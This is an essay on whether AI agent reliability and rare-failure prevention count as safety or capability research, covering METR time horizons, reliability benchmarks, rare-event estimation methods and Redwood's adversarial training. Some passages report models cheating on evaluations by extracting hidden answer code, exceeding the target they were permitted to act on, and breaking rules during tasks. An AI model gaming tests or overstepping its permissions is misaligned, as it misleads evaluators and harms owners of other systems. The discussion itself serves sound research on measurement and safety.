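Nobody has measured the bottom two rows. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A 99% horizon of 9 minutes falls in that range, so a small change in the estimated success rate could move it a long way. Still, in all three columns, an agent that completes half of its day-long tasks may be dependable only on tasks that take minutes.

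### Do agents fail at random or on particular tasks?

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as concluding that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their hazard rate declines as a task goes on. This would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, perhaps because it has already understood the problem.

Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within each task, but over the whole set the 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and the 80% horizon is about 38 minutes, just under a quarter as long. Ord noted the same possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

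Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations because they hold difficulty fixed. Zhao found no model whose hazard clearly declined within a task. For five models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, as one would expect if errors compound. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. If difficulty grows faster than the time people need, the data would look the same as if the hazard rose within each task. Telling these apart would require testing agents on one task cut to several lengths.

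When a model attempts the same tasks repeatedly, its failures cluster on particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's runs at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

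This weakens the idea that reliability and capability are one quantity. When GPT-5 fails a task six times out of six, it probably lacks some skill, and teaching it that skill would let it do more without making it more dependable elsewhere. Rare failures would occur on tasks it seems to have mastered, and six runs are too few to find them. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a better than even chance of passing all six. So METR's horizons mostly measure which tasks a model can do at all, and are weak evidence about the failures that Ngo's proposal concerns.

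METR's horizons may also overstate what agents can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates of METR horizons derived from a general capability index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Its estimates also depend on the method. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

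### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress in high-stakes fields is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and in his experience "every single nine is the same amount of work". A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986, and Karpathy remembers a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014. But he guesses that his five years at Tesla added two or three nines, and he thinks more are still to come.

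Karpathy's claim that each nine takes equal work is an impression rather than a measurement, but Ord's formula implies something similar. If time horizons double every seven months, an agent needs about two years to add a nine of reliability at any given task length, because a tenfold cut in failures takes a little over three doublings. METR's newer estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is closer to four months, which would shorten the two years to around 14 months. Either way, later nines take as much work or time as earlier ones but prevent far fewer failures. Going from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures in a hundred attempts, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents nine in ten thousand.

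Karpathy limits the point to work where failure would do too much harm. He includes production software, where a mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people, but not casual programming with AI. Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build perception and common sense from nothing, while today's models already have both. Karpathy didn't fully agree, since language models still have many gaps. If Patel is right, general progress will bring some nines of reliability with little extra effort, and the work of reaching them would be ordinary capability research.

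Karpathy also suspects that driverless cars depend more than people realise on remote staff who can step in. A car that reaches the threshold with such help can do the job, but its AI is no better than before. Anyone making this objection therefore has to specify what has become more capable. If it is the whole service, then hiring a remote operator also increases capability, though few people would call that AI capability research.

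### Targets for aircraft and industrial controls

Regulators in older industries put reliability thresholds in writing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, sets the acceptable failure rate according to severity: about one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failure conditions, one in 10 million for hazardous conditions and one in 100,000 for major ones.

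The figure of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, although people often quote it as if it covered the whole aircraft. Regulators started with a goal for the whole aircraft of no more than about one catastrophic accident caused by its systems in 10 million flight hours, then divided it among an assumed 100 conditions. The rules also prohibit designs in which any single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe, so designers rely on redundancy. If three channels each fail once in a thousand hours and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

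In industrial control, the international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the strictest, an emergency system that acts less than once a year may fail between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed. A system that works continuously may have between one dangerous failure in a billion hours and one in 100 million. A year has 8,760 hours, so one failure in 100 million hours is roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, which is numerically close to the limit for emergency systems.

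These targets are far beyond anything in METR's data. Under a constant hazard, one failure in a billion hours corresponds to a half-life of about 690 million hours, which is about 26 doublings from a 10-hour horizon. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks involve software and most failures on them harm no one.

The standards are good evidence that some jobs have thresholds, because an aircraft system that misses its reliability target doesn't fly. But they don't support calling the last gains in reliability "capability". Engineers in both industries classify this work as safety, and they set targets by the severity of each failure instead of using one overall success rate. For example, an aircraft may have a reading light that breaks every month. IEC 61508 likewise separates dangerous failures from safe ones, such as a false alarm that shuts down a plant. Both industries therefore separate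 failures much as the proposal separates catastrophic from ordinary ones, and they also treat preventing the serious failures as a condition of doing the job.

### The same unit for civilisation

AI safety researchers also measure reliability in nines. Hendrycks and Mazeika calculate that one more nine of reliability against existential catastrophe multiplies a civilisation's expected lifetime by ten. If a catastrophe has a constant 1% chance of happening in each century, it takes 100 centuries on average to arrive. If the chance is 0.1%, it takes 1,000. The mathematics is the same as for Ord's half-life, because civilisation is like an agent on a very long task that a single failure ends.

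The result depends on the lower risk lasting indefinitely and on other risks staying small by comparison. Suppose the 1% consists of 0.9% from AI and 0.1% from everything else. One more nine against the AI risk cuts it to 0.09% and the total to 0.19%, so the expected lifetime grows about fivefold.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that returns don't diminish steeply with each added nine of reliability. But if a job requires a certain level of reliability, a system can't be used for it until it reaches that level, and further nines bring the employer little. Strictly, then, the objection that reliability counts as capability covers only the nine that crosses the threshold, or at most the series leading up to it. If a delivery company is content with 99.9% and researchers continue to 99.9999% because the remaining failures could kill people, the objection is no reason to call the extra work capability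 research. How much reliability work counts as safety research would then depend on how demanding employers are, which is an odd basis for a definition of AI safety.

### When the task succeeds and someone is still harmed

The objection looks easy in the taxi example because a crash is a failure to drive. Similarly, a surgical robot that cuts an artery has failed at surgery. But a system can also cause harm while completing its task. A coding agent might finish the program it was asked for and wipe another team's database along the way. If the customer checks only the program, the run counts as a success, so preventing such deletions would not change the agent's success rate.

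OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test for something close to this, namely whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. When the task is impossible, a model fails it whether or not it stays within its limits. No measure of task success would register the improvement, though it could matter a great deal to the owners of other systems.

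Sometimes the harmful route raises the score. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Training the model not to cheat looks like a loss of capability if cheating runs count as successes, and a gain if they count as failures.

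A defender of the objection could define the job more broadly, as finishing the program without damaging anything else. Employers often do mean that, and in that case the wiped database is a failure. But if "the job" includes avoiding every harm, every improvement in safety counts as an improvement in capability by definition, and we learn nothing about reliability from the argument. The broader definition also doesn't fit misuse, where the user's job includes the harm. If someone asks a model to help make a weapon, more reliability makes things worse.

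Whether harm to outsiders counts as failure at a task depends on who sets the requirements. Aviation regulators made the safety of people on the ground a condition of flying, so an airline can't treat their deaths as outside its responsibility. A coding agent's customer may not require it to avoid damaging strangers' systems, and may have no reason to add that requirement.

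## Do rare failures decline as average performance rises?

If developers halve a model's ordinary failures, its catastrophic failures may halve too, or they may stay as frequent as before. Worst-case research is separate from average-case research only if rare failures persist as average performance rises, because then somebody has to work on them directly.

Rare failures could also decline too slowly. Model A from the first section fails harmlessly on 1% of requests and catastrophically on 1 in 100,000. If all failures became rarer at the same rate, matching Model B's catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 10 million would require a hundredfold improvement, which would also reduce Model A's harmless failures to 1 in 10,000. In the meantime, the number of catastrophes would rise whenever use of the model grew faster than its failure rate fell. Ordinary progress would help, but specialists would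 still have work to do.

Counting failures that rare takes an enormous number of runs. Researchers have mostly measured whether a model that can do a task does it every time, which is easier.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026.

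The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

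Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The group turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where it could, but some variation remained from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. The group then changed the conditions. It had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. It also made tools fail 20% of the time, for instance by timing out, and changed data formats, for instance from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules.

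The results feed twelve metrics in four dimensions, which the group took from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | An agent approves the same refund three times out of five |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives changed conditions | An agent books the wrong date because the user wrote "Friday AM" |
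| Predictability | Whether confidence matches results | An agent reports 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | An agent permanently deletes shared documents |

### How the metrics work

Outcome consistency starts from p, the share of the five runs in which the agent completes a given task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Its overall score is the average across all tasks. Of two agents that are both 60% accurate, one that solves the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one that solves every task three times out of five scores 0.04. A business could use the first agent by keeping it away from the tasks it fails, but this wouldn't work for the second, which sometimes fails every task.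 An agent that never succeeds also scores 1, because its outcomes don't vary.

This formula corrects an earlier one. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first version used an estimate of spread that was too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the estimate was 25% too large. Every task with mixed results then scored below zero, and the software raised the score to zero, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Outcome consistency scores ran from about 0.30 to 0.75 in the preprint and now run from 0.55 to 0.87. The formula doesn't explain the whole difference, because the group made other changes at the same time. The final version also closes three loopholes that had let agents reach the GAIA answers, one of them through copies posted online.

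Prompt robustness is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 40% to 36%.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But it has no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help a user pick out the tasks that went wrong. Discrimination is more useful for rare failures. The overall score uses the Brier score, which combines both. Rabanser and colleagues compute it as one minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0.

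### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. This may be because τ-bench's customer service tasks have a fixed set of tools and procedures, while GAIA's open-ended web searches can go wrong in many more ways.

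The scores on Princeton's leaderboard show where the gains are. The table averages the four least accurate and the four most accurate of the 15 agents:

| Average score | Four least accurate | Four most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29% | 78% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Predictability | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 82% | 97% |

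More accurate agents are also more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability across all 15. The group stresses how small the gain is, since reliability rises by only 0.13 as accuracy rises by 49 points. But the two scales aren't comparable, and robustness starts so close to its maximum that it has little room to rise.

Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability, partly because of how it is scored. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it seems more predictable whenever it gets more tasks right. The τ-bench agents were badly overconfident. The most and least accurate agents differ by only 0.06 in consistency and 0.04 in robustness.

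Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to do a task. But higher accuracy doesn't always come with lower consistency. The four most accurate agents on the leaderboard also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent, which completes 17% of tasks, ranks fifth in consistency, presumably because it fails most tasks every time.

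Other results support the view that progress removes failures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and it got worse in some of the newest ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The four least accurate agents broke at least one rule in about 18% of tasks, and the four most accurate in about 3%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare.

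The fall from 18% to 3% is the closest thing in the study to a decline in harmful failures, but it doesn't show that ordinary progress was the cause. Rabanser and colleagues think that developers may have trained deliberately for calibration and safety, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. If so, the newest models break fewer rules because developers worked on safety separately from capability. A 3% failure rate is also still high for high-stakes work, and even the agent with the best record broke a rule in about 1% of tasks.

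Averaging safety into the overall score would hide rare, severe failures. The safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. If the agent's overall reliability were 0.85, adding safety as a fourth component would raise it to about 0.89, even though that safety record ought to disqualify the agent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't offset any decline in it.

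### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

One argument against studying reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, because a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and complete confidence in its success is justified. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous" for current models, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect models to keep falling short because researchers design harder tests as models improve.

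The consistency formula shows how near to perfect a model has to be. For a given accuracy, outcome consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 |

At 80% accuracy, roughly the level of the best agents in the study, consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99%, there is almost no room for inconsistency. The reply is therefore sound for the models the group tested, but it weakens as accuracy rises. It is stronger for robustness, because a model can do very well on a fixed set of tasks and still fail when someone rewords them.

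Even an agent that is right 99% of the time may not be good enough if the other 1% is unpredictable. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue. They present this as their view and don't derive it from data. They also doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

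An agent with 80% accuracy has 0.7 nines, so it would need between 2.3 and 4.3 more. If METR's doubling times for task length translate into one more nine every 14 to 24 months, that would take roughly three to nine years. This range is very rough because METR's tasks are different and nobody has measured the later nines. Models aren't much closer on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4%, or 1.1 nines, on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

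Rabanser and colleagues admit that they could be wrong about the pace. A straight line through their results reaches 100% reliability in about three years. They doubt that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, much as Karpathy does. They also leave open whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning or more computing time per answer, will improve agents across the board or each part of reliability will need its own painstaking work. If the general methods are enough, the difference between worst-case and average-case performance will do little to separate safety research from capability research.

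### Do larger and newer models behave more consistently?

The idea that scale might make models less reliable predates the Princeton study. Rabanser and colleagues cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) to support the point that a highly capable system can be unreliable. Models from that time are now several generations old, and results from newer studies are mixed.

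*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the clearest advantage for strong models. It tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve long chains of requests to other software. Even the weakest model completed about 85% of the tasks at least once, but the share completed on all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86% across models. For the leading models, this share was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, while the gap was 14.6 points for GPT-5-mini and 26.3 for GPT-5.4-mini.

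Larger models also answer more consistently when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared six sizes of the Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the error rate fell from 37.3% for the smallest model to 5.8% for the largest, a factor of more than six. Inconsistency fell more slowly. The share of problems on which rewording produced conflicting results went from 47.6% to 16.5%, a factor of just under three, and almost all of that decline had happened by 14 billion parameters, where the share was 17.2%.

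Two more studies found that better models were more consistent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models repeat their successes more often on tasks they can solve, on every benchmark it used except HealthBench. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that in 8,000 runs of four models, the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also took the most consistent actions.

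By contrast, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same tools in the same order slightly more often than the larger GPT-4.1, with similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.91. GPT-4o-mini was also slightly more consistent than GPT-4o. These gaps are well within the margin of error, so they support the claim that the smaller models were as consistent as the larger ones, but not that they were more consistent. The measure matters in practice, because 90% of results were correct when tool choices were steadier, compared with 61% when they were less steady. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) compared models of different sizes from the same developer. In one family the larger model's results were much less reproducible, while in the Mistral family the difference wasn't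 significant.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing work, covers more recent models and shows how little a single score reveals:

| Model | Success in one run | Success in all eight runs | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
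| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 64% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average score, but only one of them has any tasks that it always gets right. Gemini 3.8 Flash is less than half as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 but repeats as large a share of its successes. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, matches it on a single run but does worse over eight runs.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in task difficulty. A weak model always fails a hard task, a better one sometimes succeeds, and a strong enough one always succeeds, so consistency on that task falls and then rises as models improve. In *APIFlow-Bench*, nearly every task was within reach of every model, so the leading models were mostly past the stage of mixed results. On the auditing tasks, where the best model succeeds 69% of the time, most models are still at that stage.

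Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a similar pattern when they split models' error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. They sampled each model at least 30 times per question and calculated what share of the total error was variance. As Qwen 3 models grew, that share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

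Random errors can become rarer even as they make up a larger share of all errors. Suppose a small model is wrong 20% of the time and half its errors are random, while a larger one is wrong 10% of the time and 70% of its errors are random. Random errors fall from 10% of answers to 7%. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors overall, with the fastest improvement on the hardest questions, but that a growing share of the remaining errors were random. They also found that errors became more random the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, which is a bad sign for long tasks where a mistake can't be undone.

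### From inconsistent runs to rare disasters

All these studies concern failures that are common compared with the catastrophes in Ngo's proposal. The Princeton group ran each agent five times on each of 191 tasks under normal conditions, for a total of 955 runs per agent. If an agent caused a disaster at random once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing a disaster in those 955 runs would be about 9%.

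The design of the metrics also limits what they can show about rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues built them so that accuracy gains wouldn't automatically count as reliability gains, and they describe accuracy as the rate of failures and reliability as their nature. If an agent always fails the same 10% of tasks and, after an upgrade, always fails the same 1%, its outcome consistency is 1 both before and after, even though it fails a tenth as often. Rare failures can therefore decline steeply while the reliability score stays flat. A flat score means that the remaining failures are no easier to anticipate.

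Counts of success and failure also leave out how bad each failure is. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, also measured the size of errors. It ran GPT-6 Astra and two other models ten times on each of 45 tasks. On tasks with a yes-or-no result, Astra was consistent enough that its chance of succeeding every time was close to its chance of succeeding at least once. On tasks that asked for a numerical estimate, the best of several attempts was almost exactly right for all three models, but the worst was about ten times further off. A minority of attempts produced the large errors. When Astra had to give a range instead of a single number, its worst result got sharply worse as the number of attempts grew.

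## Does preventing rare failures take different methods?

Ngo expects research on the worst case to look fairly different from research on average performance. If he is right, a reader could classify a project by its methods. The methods differ more clearly in how researchers measure failures than in how they train models.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence:

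upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the model could still be failing once in 333. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the tester needs about 470,000 runs. Measuring an average takes far fewer runs, since 1,000 are enough to estimate a 90% success rate to within about two percentage points.

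The rule assumes that the test runs resemble real use, so it gives no assurance about a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test. In 2,000 runs, the original and retrained models typically both had no failures, so the test put the same upper limit of about 0.15% on both failure rates and couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had. The same problem affects published safety tests. They cite a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs, which by the rule of three is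 compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 930.

### Forecasting from the most extreme cases

Researchers can learn about failures that a test was too small to catch by measuring how close the test came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, does this using a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Every response in a test may be harmless even though some queries had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour and others had a 1 in a billion chance.

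The method takes the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extrapolates from them. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

log(−log Q(n)) = c − d · log n

where c and d come from fitting a line to the ten queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. Among 10,000 queries, the worst should therefore succeed about once in 460 attempts, and among 100,000, about once in 60.

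To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to draw out instructions for making it. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers and judging them. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

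They also tried a forecast based on typical queries, by fitting a bell curve to the scores of the whole test set. In predicting how often a query would pass a high threshold, the forecast from the ten most extreme queries missed by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average. The bell curve missed by 3.3 with 100 test queries and by 4.0 with 1,000, so more data made it worse. This is good evidence for Ngo's view, because even a precise estimate of typical behaviour predicted the tail poorly.

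The extrapolation assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries in real use as in the test, but attackers adapt. Anthropic also checked it only on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

ARC works on a harder version of the problem, which it calls low-probability estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied it in small language models, using a deliberately harmless event. A model reads random text from a specified source and outputs the next token (a word or part of a word) that it scores highest. The task is to estimate how often the model will output one particular token. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, so for the rarest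 tokens, plain sampling had less than a 0.01% chance of producing the event even once.

Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods. Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered source q, chosen to make the event common, and corrects for the alteration:

event rate = average over x drawn from q of [ p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not) ]

Here p(x) is the input's probability under the original source. Suppose an event has a true rate of 1 in a million, and the altered source makes every input that triggers it 100,000 times more likely. A thousand samples will then contain about 100 events. Each event gets a weight of 1/100,000, so the weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by the thousand samples gives 1 in a million.

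The other family of methods, activation extrapolation, works on the network's internal states. One such method splits each state into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so 1,000 runs yield a million combinations. The result is approximate because the two parts don't vary quite independently.

Importance sampling did better overall, and both families beat plain sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest events and reports a rate of zero, while the recombination method tends to report too high a rate. They built a third method that often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could do best because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator therefore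 has to decide how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm before choosing an estimator.

Researchers have since studied larger models and failures that arise from chance in the model's output, with the input held fixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it answered harmfully at least once for 74% of them. To estimate such rates, Angell and colleagues push the model's internal activity in a harmful direction, sample from the altered model and reweight the results. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

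Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely. For one set of checkable events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the retraining counted. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model, exaggerate the reversal until failures are common, and extrapolate back to estimate the original model's failure rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling budget to partial outputs that seem to be heading towards a failure.

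ARC wants to avoid sampling altogether. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that calculates a simple network's average output from its weights, without running the network. With the computing that plain sampling would need for N runs, the algorithm can sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. So far this works only on untrained networks with random weights.

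ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why knowing a network's structure could help so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, and multiplying the estimates gives a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸, which would take about 10¹⁸ samples to measure directly. Multiplying works here because the conditions are independent; if they always occurred together, the rate would be one in a million.

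Testers can measure average accuracy without any of these methods. Almost all of the methods, however, require someone to specify the failure in advance, so a developer can use them to find out how often a known kind of failure happens but not what other kinds exist.

### Training for the mean or for the tail

Ordinary training minimises the mean loss, so each kind of request counts in proportion to how often it appears. Developers can instead use worst-group training, which divides the data into groups and minimises the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss. They can also minimise CVaR, the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, for example by updating the model only on the tenth of each batch with the highest loss.

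Suppose a medical chatbot receives 90% routine questions, 9% unusual ones and 1% emergencies. A developer has to choose among three models, and each model's loss is the same for every question within a group:

| | Routine | Unusual | Emergency | Mean loss | CVaR, worst 10% | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 | 4 | 20 | **1.46** | 5.6 | 20 |
| Model D | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2.22 | **4.2** | 15 |
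| Model E | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.30 | 6.0 | **6** |

Each target selects a different model. Emergencies have a weight of only 1% in the mean and 10% in this version of CVaR, but they alone determine the worst-group loss of C and D. If the developer narrowed CVaR to the worst 1% of cases, only emergencies would count, and E would have the best score on that measure too. E performs best of the three in an emergency but worst for everyone else. Ngo expects commercial pressure to settle this kind of trade-off in favour of C.

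Changing the target changes the method only slightly, though. The developer uses the same data and training algorithm but weights the data differently. A company might use worst-group training simply so that its speech recognition works for customers with any accent.

Reweighting also can't help with a failure that is missing from the data, since none of the three targets includes it. ARC hopes eventually to train networks on estimates calculated from their weights, and those estimates could include a dangerous event that never came up in training. In adversarial training, a much more developed method, someone looks for the missing examples.

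### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to use adversarial training to make a system that never failed in a particular way. Paul Christiano had proposed the project. It resembles his earlier model of learning with catastrophes, because people could judge any example during training but couldn't check every output once the system was in use.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a task with no real danger. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The system was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character, so a second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each new sentence was to introduce one and blocked the risky sentences. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

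The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled examples. Redwood then attacked it in three rounds and trained new versions on the results. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier mistook for harmless text. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased their successful attempts. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The team also blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

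| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |

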